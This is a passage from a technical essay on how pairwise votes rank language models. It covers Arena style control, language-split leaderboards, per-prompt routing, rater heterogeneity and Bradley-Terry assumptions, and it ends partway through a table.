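Opposite strengths can also cancel within the answers to a single kind of prompt. Suppose A answers 80% of questions correctly and B answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A alone is right on 24% of questions and B alone on 14%. On the other 62%, both are right or both are wrong. If raters always pick the correct answer when there is only one, but prefer B's clearer writing in 58% of the remaining cases, A's win rate is

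$$0.24+0.62\times0.42\approx50\%$$

Sorting the prompts by topic won't reveal this if the pattern is the same in every topic. The votes will split about evenly in each one, even though a buyer who needs correct answers should choose A.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt used LLM judges' preferences to rank between 10 and 27 models on five benchmarks whose questions have known answers. In about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. Whether an answer repeated itself could change the judges' preference rate from 81% to 29% in these pairs, but had no effect when only one answer was correct.

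The resulting rankings still closely matched rankings by accuracy, and correcting for style made little difference. This is good evidence that judges can separate models whose accuracy clearly differs. The evidence is weaker for two models with almost the same accuracy, because a modest style advantage may hide or reverse the small difference between them. Human raters, who often can't check an answer, may rely on style even more.

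### Style control

One way to estimate the effect of presentation is to include it in the statistical model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, do this by adding style differences to the difference between two models' Bradley-Terry scores. (The method dates from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an earlier posting of the same article.) In simplified form, the log-odds of a vote for A become

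$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=u_A-u_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that feature influences votes. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is

$$z_{\text{length}}=\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

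Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 40 and 20 words differ by 0.33 on this scale, while answers of 520 and 500 words differ by 0.02. The regression estimates the style effects and the model scores together. The adjusted scores then predict how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose B's answers are always twice as long as A's, so that $z=-1/3$, and that the effect of length is $\gamma=0.9$. Length then gives B an advantage of 0.3 in log-odds. If the raw votes are even, A must have an equal advantage in everything else:

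$$u_A-u_B-0.3=0,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3}}\approx0.57$$

Removing the length advantage raises A's preference rate from 50% to about 57%, a lead of 52 Elo points. That lead is larger than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's overall leaderboard.

Adjusting for style has had large effects on model rankings. When Li and colleagues first controlled for it, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest influence. On Scale AI's leaderboard, answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than their rivals won only 20% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

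The adjusted figure makes sense for a buyer who will tell both models how long their answers should be, or who thinks that raters choose long answers out of habit and would tire of them in daily use. A buyer who will use the models as they are should usually start with the raw rate, because their users will get B's long answers too. If those users find the extra detail helpful, the adjustment removes something they value.

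Longer answers may also have better content. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer longer and may make it better. The regression doesn't separate such an explanation from padding, so it may attribute the benefit of both to length. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emotional tone and gives a similar warning that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

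Scale's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But thinking takes time, and if it also improved the answers, the control would penalise the model for that improvement.

If B's answers are always twice as long as A's, votes between A and B can't separate the effect of length from a difference in quality. A 50% split could mean that voters strongly prefer longer answers but A's content is better, or that length has no effect and the content is equally good. An estimate of the length effect from existing votes has to use votes on other models and assume that length matters equally there. A more direct test is to instruct B to write answers as short as A's and collect new votes, although the shorter answers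 may lose some content.

### Whether languages explain Arena's even results

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (May 2026), Moondra, Lanka and colleagues argue that near-even results on Arena often come from combining groups of votes that favor different models. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 separate rankings to smaller sets of votes, grouped by language, language family, task and combinations of these.

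Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same two models, though their abstract gives the share as nearly two thirds. The global ranking gave the winner of a vote a probability of 70% or more in only about one case in ten. Rankings within languages separated the models much more clearly, with gaps up to about 100 times larger. Some models also ranked very differently across languages. Grok 4, for example, was third globally but last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

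If language groups explain most of the near-even results on Arena, then for many pairs of models that look evenly matched, voters prefer each model in different languages. Models quite plausibly differ in how well they write Hungarian or Arabic, but several of the figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

Votes cancel whenever a model wins some comparisons and loses others. The cancelled share is twice the losing model's share of the votes, so a 64% win rate gives $2\times36\%=72\%$. The same 72% would appear if the better model in every pair had a 64% chance of winning with every voter, in every language. The 72% figure implies that the more successful model in each pair won about 64% of the decisive votes on average, but it can't show whether the other 36% came from a different group of people.

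Moondra and colleagues also describe the top 50 models on Arena's website as statistically indistinguishable, but they understate the leader's chance of winning. They put it at 53% for the 50-point gap between first and 50th place, when a 50-point lead on the Elo scale means 57%. They used $e$ instead of 10 as the base in the formula, although their paper says that 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the paper's own global ranking, the first model has 1,144 points and the 50th has 876, so by the Elo formula the first should beat the 50th about 82% of the time.

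A more serious problem with the sharp rankings within languages is that Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups contained as few as 50 votes. Fifty votes are too few to estimate scores for 52 models. Many models would appear only once or twice, and a model that won its only comparison has no finite best score, because the fit keeps improving as the score rises. Even random votes would produce huge gaps between models in such a group, and the ranking would then match those votes very well.

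Arena's own figures suggest much more uncertainty. In December 2025, Arena's French leaderboard had 52,096 votes on 178 models, far more votes than most groups in the analysis could have had. Its top ten models' scores still had margins of error of 21 to 51 points, and the top-ranked model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 38.

Moondra and colleagues also selected five rankings that together cover more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gives its winner a high enough probability. Five randomly ordered rankings with large enough gaps would cover about 97% of the votes, whether or not voters belonged to five groups with different preferences. Each has a 50% chance of placing the winner of a vote above the loser, so the chance that all five place the loser higher is 1 in 32.

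The analysis also compares the language rankings with rankings from random groups of votes, which had smaller gaps. If the random groups were the same size as the language groups, this would be good evidence that language matters, because overfitting would affect both equally. But the paper doesn't give their sizes, and larger random groups would have smaller gaps even if language made no difference. Rankings by task alone also had small gaps, as expected if overfitting caused the gaps, since ten broad tasks leave many votes in each group. The comparison with random groups also doesn't test the claim about five rankings.

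A fairer test would be to fit each language's ranking to half of its votes and use it to predict the other half. If the language rankings predicted those votes better than the global ranking did, the difference would measure how much language matters. Some of that difference could still come from people disagreeing about the same prompt, since changing the language also changes the voters.

### A ranking for each prompt

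Frick and colleagues tested their predictions on new votes. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, estimates a separate set of Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt. They took a small language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each model being compared. They then trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes involving 130 models so that the scores predicted which model won. The trained system takes only the prompt as input, so it can predict which model will do better before either has written an answer.

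Prompt-to-Leaderboard makes narrow categories easier to study because it can learn from votes on similar prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking based on SQL votes alone needs 3,000 to 5,000 of them, and collecting that many would take about a million votes in total. To rank models for a company, Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts their win rates on each of the company's prompts and averages them. The averages no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so it fits a new set of scores to them. In tests on two large categories, Chinese and maths, 100 to 250 prompts were enough for the combined ranking to settle close to the one from actual votes.

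The main test used 41,507 votes held out of training. The system predicted these votes better than the ordinary leaderboard did, and its improvement over the leaderboard was several times as large as the leaderboard's improvement over a coin flip. This is much stronger evidence that win rates vary between prompts than the language rankings are, because a system that had only memorised chance patterns in the training votes would predict new ones badly. Some of the variation may still come from raters, since a prompt's wording and language give clues about who wrote it.

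For some pairs, the predicted order depends on the task. The predictions put OpenAI's o1-mini well ahead of GPT-4o on arithmetic and well behind it on a suspenseful horror story. They put the larger o1 about even with the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini on some creative tasks, even though o1 is well ahead in maths. Nobody can check the predicted rate for a single prompt directly, because hardly any Arena prompt recurs with the same pair of models.

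### What choosing the better model for each prompt could gain

If two models are even overall because their strengths cancel, using each where it is stronger should beat both. Write $p(x)$ for A's chance of winning on prompt $x$, and suppose a router always picks the model with the better chance. Against B alone, the router wins with probability $p(x)$ when it picks A. When it picks B, the comparison is between B and itself, which is even. For two models with an overall win rate of 50%, the router's win rate against either one is

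$$\frac12+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left|\,p(x)-\frac12\,\right|$$

In the coding and writing example, $p(x)$ is always 30 percentage points from one half, so the router wins 65% of the time, a lead of about 108 Elo points. The router gains nothing when every comparison is a toss-up or when raters' tastes split evenly on each prompt.

Routing prompts between real models by broad category may gain very little. Suppose a company sends software prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 (High) and everything else to Claude Fable 5.2 (Max). If Opus leads in software by the minimum of 13 points, and software prompts are as common as on Arena, this combination would beat Fable alone only 50.6% of the time. The gain would be larger if Fable's software score is well below the maximum in the table, or if the router could also pick the better model for each kind of software prompt.

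Frick and colleagues' router picks a model for each prompt. Its lead over the best single model on Arena was 25 points, and it grew to 51 points, a win rate of about 57%, when they compared scores in each one's weakest category. This router was the best of four, and they couldn't explain why it beat two larger ones, so chance may account for part of its lead. But all four outscored the best single model. One of the routers also beat every model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, so the gains don't come only from picking answers in a style that voters like.

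In February 2026, Arena released its own router, Max. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, it was trained on more than 5 million votes and ranked first on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1,500. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that a later version, which also handles images, outranked every model it could choose from in all the arenas it supports except two image-editing arenas, where it came second.

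A company that builds a router from its own votes can easily overestimate the benefit. Suppose two models are exactly even on every prompt, and the company divides 1,000 votes into 20 categories of 50. In most categories, one model or the other will be ahead by chance, so a router that uses the leader in each category would appear to win about 53% of the time against either model alone. With new votes, that rate would fall back to about 50%. The company should therefore use one set of votes to choose the model for each category and another to measure the gain.

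## Raters who want different things

If half of all raters firmly prefer model A and the other half firmly prefer model B, A wins 50% of the votes, just as it would if every rater flipped a coin. If each rater votes only once, no analysis of the votes can distinguish the two situations.

### Why single votes can't reveal two camps

Let $p$ be one rater's chance of voting for A, which may vary from rater to rater, and let $W$ be its average. Leaving ties aside, the proof takes two lines:

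$$P(\text{a random rater votes for }A)=\mathbb{E}[p]=W$$

$$P(k\text{ of }n\text{ raters vote for }A)=\binom{n}{k}W^k(1-W)^{n-k}$$

The second line follows from the first because different raters vote independently. The probabilities of the possible results depend only on the average of $p$, so they are the same for a million raters who each flip a coin as for a million raters split evenly between firm supporters of each model.

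Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, extend this to raters who have no preference but must name a winner. They prove that an even forced-choice result on one pair of answers could come from raters who waver, two camps with firm, opposing preferences, raters without a preference who pick at random, or any mixture of these. A test that uses only single votes to decide between two such populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

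### What a second vote adds

Having raters repeat the same comparison, as Quirk's recommends for product tests that split evenly, separates those who choose at random from those with a firm preference. If raters repeat their choice 70% of the time, about 47 of them are enough for an 80% chance of showing that they aren't all choosing at random. Detecting a 70% win rate takes the same number of raters.

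The beta-binomial model describes populations between the two extremes. Each rater has a personal win rate $p$, which comes from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and each of that rater's votes goes to A with probability $p$. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, set the shape of the curve:

$$p\sim\text{Beta}(a,b),\qquad W=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad r=\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

The variance of $p$ is $rW(1-W)$, so $r$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between raters. It is the same quantity as the correlation $\rho$ in the design effect. Two votes by one rater agree if both go to A or both go to B:

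$$P(\text{agree})=\mathbb{E}\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]=1-2(1-r)W(1-W)$$

When $W$ is one half, this simplifies to $0.5+0.5r$. The table shows what to expect from an even result if each rater votes twice or four times.

| $r$ | Two votes agree | Four votes split 4–0 | Four votes split 3–1 | Four votes split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every rater flips a coin) | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 17.5% |
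| 1 (two firm camps) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two votes per person are enough to estimate how much raters differ, but not how they differ. For example, each person's two votes would agree 70% of the time on average if 20% of raters always chose A, 20% always chose B and 60% flipped coins. The same would happen if everyone had a moderate preference, with half choosing A about 82% of the time and half choosing B about 82% of the time. Most users in the first population wouldn't mind which model they got, while nearly everyone in the second would. Four votes per person help distinguish the two populations, because 22.5% of raters would split 2–2 in the first and 13.5% in the second.

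Asking people to vote twice also can't separate those who waver from those who have no preference, since both repeat their choice about half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a tie button can separate them, and that evaluators need both repeated votes and ties to distinguish all the explanations. The proof assumes that people without a preference press the button. In the experiments with identical crisps, about 70% of people named a favourite anyway, which suggests that many won't press it.

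### Repeating the answers or repeating the models

With language models, the second vote can be on the same two answers or on new answers from the same two models. A vote on new answers shows whether a rater keeps favouring one model. A repeated preference may reflect the rater's taste or what the rater asks about. For example, a programmer who asks about code both times may pick the better coding model both times. Giving all raters the same prompts rules out the second explanation.

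If people judge the same answers again, they may repeat their choice because one answer is better. The remedy is to have different people judge those answers as well. All three situations in the next table give an overall win rate of 50%.

| Situation | A person agrees with their own earlier vote | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 100% | 50% |
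| Everyone agrees which answer is better, and it is A's on half the prompts | 100% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two agreement rates measures lasting disagreement. When a pair of answers splits the votes evenly, the gap is exactly $r/2$.

Retests of this kind are rare for language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal memories. Under ordinary instructions the result was close to even, with 38.7% preferring the answer with memory, 41.9% preferring the one without, and 19.4% having no preference. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later and picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" but only 59% of those they had rated "slightly better".

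For an evenly split pair, 68% agreement would mean an $r$ of 0.36. That could happen if 36% of people had firm preferences and the rest guessed, or if everyone had a firm preference but voted against it one time in five. With so few people, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so there are no votes from other people on the same answers to compare with theirs.

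### Even results in consumer tests

Consumer researchers have used repeated preference tests for decades. In an example from Quirk's, 250 people compare two oatmeal recipes twice. Recipe A gets about 55% of the first votes, which isn't a significant lead. In the second test, 40 people switch from A to B and 40 from B to A.

If the 80 people who switched were guessing, about 80 other guessers must have repeated their choice by luck. So roughly 160 people, or 64%, couldn't tell the recipes apart, and the remaining 90 prefer A by 57 to 33. If the 170 people who didn't switch had split 85 to 85, the same calculation would give two opposed groups of 45, each 18% of the sample, and 160 people who would be happy with either recipe.

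This estimate is too high if people switch for other reasons. Quirk's notes that someone with a weak preference may choose the other product the second time to even things up. The article recommends testing for a lead only among people who didn't switch, and reports that this produced 13 more significant results in a database of 119 tests. Some of those may be false positives, since the article uses a 90% confidence level, at which one test in ten finds a difference between identical products. In many of the tests, an estimated 60% to 80% of people couldn't tell the products apart.

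Baverstock, Cho and Zach (2017) describe a case in which an even result hid two groups. Five prototypes of a product differed in many sensory attributes, but consumers as a whole showed no significant preference. A method from the research company Ipsos then divided the consumers into two groups with distinct preferences. Ipsos sells this kind of analysis, and a program that sorts people by their preferences will find groups even in random votes. The evidence for the groups is stronger if they also differ in votes the program hasn't used.

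ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing* suggest a way to find such groups without repeated votes. If two products get equal votes but a detailed sensory analysis finds differences between them, the guidelines treat this as a strong sign of two equal groups with opposite preferences. That conclusion seems too strong, because ordinary buyers may not notice those differences or may not care about them.

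Standard software can fit the beta-binomial model to repeated votes and test whether $r$ is above zero. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, one program's p-values are probably a little too large, partly because the test must account for the lower limit on the spread. *A Bayesian Approach to Analyzing Replicated Preference Tests* (Dubnicka, 2013) gives methods for estimating the probability of consistent choices directly, including in tests with a "no preference" option.

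### Identifying hidden types of rater

A company that wants to serve each group of users separately has to learn what each group likes, which is harder than measuring $r$. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that single pairwise votes can't reveal what each group likes, however many people vote. In the paper's model, each answer has features such as relevance and style, and each user has a list of weights, $\beta$, for those features. A user's votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the weighted sum of the features as the score.

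Suppose half the users have weights $\beta$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, $-\beta$. If $d$ is the difference in features between two answers and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the first answer's share of the votes is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta\cdot d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot d)=\tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. The votes split evenly for every possible pair of answers, whether the users' preferences are strong, weak or absent. Collecting votes on more varied answers therefore doesn't help if each user still votes once.

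Offering three answers helps distinguish raters who want different things from raters who choose at random. Suppose half the users want the shortest possible answer and half want the longest. Any two answers of different lengths will split their votes evenly. If they can choose between a short, a medium and a long answer, nobody will pick the medium one, whereas raters choosing at random would pick it a third of the time.

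When users choose among three or more answers, one choice per user is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights if the answers vary enough in all their features, extreme weights are rare enough, and users' preferences are unrelated to the answers they see. The last condition would probably fail on a site like Arena, where users write their own prompts and people who want code see different answers from people who want poems.

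Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and a program sorted the users into types and trained a model for each type. For the two opposed personalities, the best of these models predicted preferences with 58.4% accuracy from three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% from pairwise votes. Accuracy for the remaining personality was slightly lower with three-way choices. Models that were given the users' true types and trained on more votes reached 76% and 77% for the opposed pair, so adding a third option solved only part of the problem in practice.

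Pairwise votes can also identify a user's weights if the user votes on enough pairs, and those pairs are varied enough to cover every feature. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* leaves this out when it says that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. It also credits the result to "Qin et al.", but the paper it cites is by Chidambaram and colleagues. The impossibility result therefore doesn't contradict the benefit of a second vote. Two votes per person can show that people differ and by how much, but finding out what each person wants takes many more.

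Single votes also don't measure how much each group would gain or lose. If half the users find A far more useful and half find B slightly more useful, the votes may split evenly even though choosing A for everyone would do more good. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when users differ, nobody can recover the average benefit from anonymous votes.

### HUMAINE

Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to paid participants, runs HUMAINE, a study of how people judge chatbots. People in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice. They compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and pick an overall winner or call a tie. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026.

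Prolific first tried to predict the winner from the conversations, using features such as length, structure, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy did not rise above about 66%. Having an LLM judge read both conversations, or giving it the rater's reasons for earlier votes, changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Searching for hidden classes of rater did not improve it.

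The remaining 34% could be personal taste or wavering. Prolific says that only a test-retest study could distinguish the two, and it hadn't run one. A perfect predictor should be right at least as often as people repeat their own votes, so if people repeated 80% of their votes, the current predictors would be missing real preferences. If people repeated only 55% to 66%, wavering alone could explain the predictors' limited accuracy.

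Prolific also found that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's five ratings, and considers the closeness to 66% probably not a coincidence. But this is weak evidence of a natural limit, because share of variance and rate of correct guesses are different measures (random guesses are right 50% of the time but explain none of the variance).

According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, though the detailed figure behind this measures only how much people wrote in their optional comments. Even 1% can matter when two models are close. If raters fell into two equally large groups, and group membership explained 1% of the variance in votes, A could win 55% of the votes in one group and 45% in the other. The groups would then favour different models, each by about 35 Elo points, even though the overall result was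 even.

On Prolific's leaderboards, models that it describes as strong on substance, such as DeepSeek's, rank three or four places higher on average in the US than in the UK, while more stylish ones, such as Claude Opus, rank three or four places higher in the UK. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier round with 27 models, found that age was the largest source of disagreement among the groups it compared.

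Prolific then looked at how each person's ratings fit together, and sorted 48,864 decisive votes into three families of judgement style:

- In 42% of votes, nearly all the separate ratings favoured the overall winner.
- In 41%, some ratings favoured the winner and the rest were ties.
- In 17%, at least one rating favoured the loser.

People tended to repeat their style. Among the 9,681 who made at least two comparisons, the same detailed pattern recurred 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. People also differed in how readily they picked a winner instead of voting for a tie. To measure this, Prolific predicted which votes would be ties, then scored the predictions by how often they rated an actual tie as more likely to be a tie than a decisive vote. Guessing would score 0.5. Adding the rater's own history raised the score from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70.

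For the pairs of models with the most votes, a model's share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. Prolific calculates the styles from the same ratings that it then splits by style, so these differences could appear even if everyone had the same tastes. Suppose A usually writes better and B is usually more accurate. Votes decided by writing quality will mostly go to A, and votes decided by accuracy will mostly go to B, even if the same people cast both. Prolific acknowledges that a style describes a judgement and doesn't predict it. A better test would be to assign each person a style based on their earlier votes about other models, and then check whether it predicts their new votes.

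Prolific concludes that people largely agree on which answer is better when they choose one, and differ mainly in how they decide. The evidence for agreement is limited, because participants cast only about two decisive votes each, spread over 1,275 possible pairs of models, and just one in ten made five or more comparisons. Even strong personal tastes would be hard to detect in such short histories. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't fully check its analysis. It also has a commercial interest in its recommendation that evaluators study raters more closely.

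### Several people judging the same answers

HUMAINE's participants each held their own conversations, so their votes can't show whether two people would disagree about the same pair of answers. Other researchers have collected data that make such comparisons easier, with PRISM (2024) an important early example. It had 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites it as evidence that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context.

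*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which contains over 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, Italy, France, Brazil and India. Some prompts were shown to more than one person so that researchers can measure disagreement on the same prompt. Participants chose among four answers, and the median participant contributed 26 conversations. The four-way choices and repeated participation both help with the problem that Chidambaram and colleagues identified, which arises when each person casts a single pairwise vote.

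Other datasets have several ratings for each pair of answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one in which three to five skilled annotators rated each pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses another, MultiPref, and sorts its 10,461 pairs by whether annotators were unanimous, diverged, or most often chose a tie. This sorting separates ties from disagreement, but annotators may diverge because their tastes differ or because one of them was careless.

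In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), several readers judged the same 60 pairs of stories. The paper treats the combined preference rate with caution and also gives each reader's own rate. Comparing individual rates is an easy way to look for groups of readers with opposing preferences, because one reader at 80% and another at 20% average to the same 50% as two undecided readers. With 60 votes, each reader's rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, so only large differences between readers can be detected. All the readers saw each pair in the same order, so a shared habit of choosing the first story would look like agreement.

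### How much of the disagreement is stable taste

Researchers disagree about what such differences mean. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences between annotators reflect the diversity of human values rather than errors. It recommends that datasets include each annotator's ratings instead of only an average, as an update to the HelpSteer2 dataset now does.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. It compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, by 0.242 on the study's scale, and averaging came close at 0.229. Majority voting and using only unanimous cases did worse. The paper concludes that disagreement carries useful information, which may well be true, but the information needn't be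 about values. Even if five raters share the same values and sometimes make mistakes, a 3–2 vote suggests a closer case than a 5–0 vote, and majority voting discards that difference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded preferences aren't stable tastes. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their own answers to the same questions at another time. People often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better, and less stable when the question is ambiguous or involves values. Two closely matched models probably produce many comparisons without a clear winner.

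In tests on two datasets, one of them PRISM, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that inconsistent annotators can change a result substantially. However, noise may not explain the whole change, because removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, and inconsistent annotators may hold different values from the rest.

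It is plausible that most disagreement is unstable, but this has not been well tested for language models. It fits the consumer tests in which most people couldn't tell the products apart, and the retest in which people changed their minds about a third of the time. But that retest involved only ten people, and two versions of a crisp or an oatmeal may be harder to tell apart than two chatbots. A minority with firm tastes can also be large enough to matter. In the even version of the oatmeal example, 36% of people have a real preference, and a company that sells only one recipe disappoints half of them.

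Raters can also disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will vote the same way if asked again, so Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks can't detect the problem. An evaluator could instead ask separately which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. If the raters agree on both questions, their original disagreement came from interpreting "helpful" differently.

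Raters with firm and opposite preferences may still find both answers acceptable, a situation that *Hidden Consensus* says earlier work on combining preferences has neglected. Suppose half the raters prefer A's cover letters and half prefer B's, but 95% would happily send either one. The evaluator can find this out by asking after each vote whether both letters were good enough to send. A company that has this result can then buy the cheaper model.

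## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about an even pair

Whether people would really split their votes evenly between two models with equal scores depends on the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. Four of them matter for an even pair:

1. Each model has one score. Fang and colleagues point out that $n$ competitors have $n(n-1)/2$ win rates but only $n-1$ free scores. For Arena's 427 models, 426 numbers have to reproduce 90,951 win rates. If A and B have equal scores, the model has no way to express that A does better than B against one particular opponent.
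2. A logistic curve converts score differences into win rates. Any symmetric curve gives 50% for a difference of zero, so the choice of curve matters only when the evidence is indirect. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, D beats C 75% and B beats D 75%. On the logistic curve, A's odds against C are 9 to 1 and B's are $3\times3$, also 9 to 1, so A and B are even. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve instead, would have B beating A about 53% of the time.
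3. The votes are independent. Votes that share a rater or a prompt make the margin of error too small. The usual theory also assumes that the choice of which models to compare has nothing to do with their strength. On Arena it does: Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a comparison, so similar models meet more often.
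4. The win probability is the same for every prompt and every rater. Two models with equal scores should then be even on coding prompts, on poems and with every voter. The split by task and the split by taste both break this assumption.

### The third-opponent test

If $u_A=u_B$, then $u_A-u_C=u_B-u_C$ for any third model C, so A and B must have the same win rate against C. Anyone with votes on all three pairs can check this.

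Suppose A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's odds against B are the ratio of their odds against C:

$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.55/0.45}=\frac{2.33}{1.22}\approx1.91,\qquad P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1.91}{2.91}\approx66\%$$

An observed 50% between A and B contradicts this prediction, but with 100 votes on each of the three pairs, the discrepancy is 1.8 standard errors, just short of significance. About 240 votes on each pair would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

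Any rating system that derives win rates from the difference between two scores, whatever curve it uses, implies that two evenly matched models have equal win rates against any third. Fang and colleagues describe a property that all such systems share, strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. When A and B are exactly even, the rule applies in both directions, so A must do at least as well as B against C, and B at least as well as A. If an even pair has clearly different win rates against C, that result counts against all these systems, including Bradley-Terry.

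### Averaging over prompts

The test can fail even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right for every type of prompt. Suppose half the prompts are coding and half are prose. On coding, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −1. On prose, A scores −2 and the other two stay the same.

| Comparison | Coding | Prose | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| A beats C | 95% | 27% | 61% |
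| B beats C | 73% | 73% | 73% |

A and B are even overall, but B does much better against C. No single set of scores can reproduce the last column.

Averaging win rates across prompts also shrinks differences that don't cancel. Suppose A leads B by 3 in log-odds on half the prompts and by 1 on the other half. A wins 95.3% and 73.1% of the votes, or 84.2% overall, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.67, less than the average lead of 2. In Elo points, the lead shrinks from 347 to 290. The logistic curve is steeper near 50% than near 100%, so A loses more votes when its lead drops from 2 to 1 than it gains when its lead rises from 2 to 3. This effect may explain some of the closeness between leading models on a leaderboard, if their relative strength varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

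Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, simulated a strong case of model scores varying by prompt. Four models had average scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the first model's score varied far more than the others'. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores were 0.54, 0.63, −0.25 and −0.93, so the range shrank from 4 to about 1.6 and the first two models swapped ranks.

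Those two models also ended up only 16 Elo points apart. The fitted scores imply that the first would win about 48% of its comparisons with the second, but the simulation's settings imply a true rate of about 56%. The first model ranks lower because its results vary so much that it often loses to the two weak models, which the second beats more reliably.

### How the schedule changes the scores

When no scores can reproduce the observed win rates, the fit has to compromise. Let $W_{ij}$ be model $i$'s win rate against model $j$, and $q_{ij}$ the share of all votes that compare them. At the best-fitting scores, every model $i$ satisfies

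$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,W_{ij}=\sum_j q_{ij}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

The left side is the model's actual share of wins, and the right side is the share that the scores predict. The fit matches each model's total, but not necessarily the result of any particular pair.

Two models can therefore get equal scores even if one usually wins their direct comparisons. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% and B beats C 75%, with equal numbers of votes on each pair. A and B both win 57.5% of their votes, so they get the same score, and the fit predicts an even result between them. If a near-copy of C is added to the leaderboard, again with equal votes on every pair, B benefits more because it beats models like C more often than A does. B then leads A by 36 Elo points, although it still loses to A 60% of the time.

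The number of votes on each pair matters too. Every row of the next table uses the win rates from the earlier example, in which A beats C 70% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A and B are even.

| Votes between A and B | Votes on each of the other two pairs | A's fitted lead in Elo points | Predicted win rate of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
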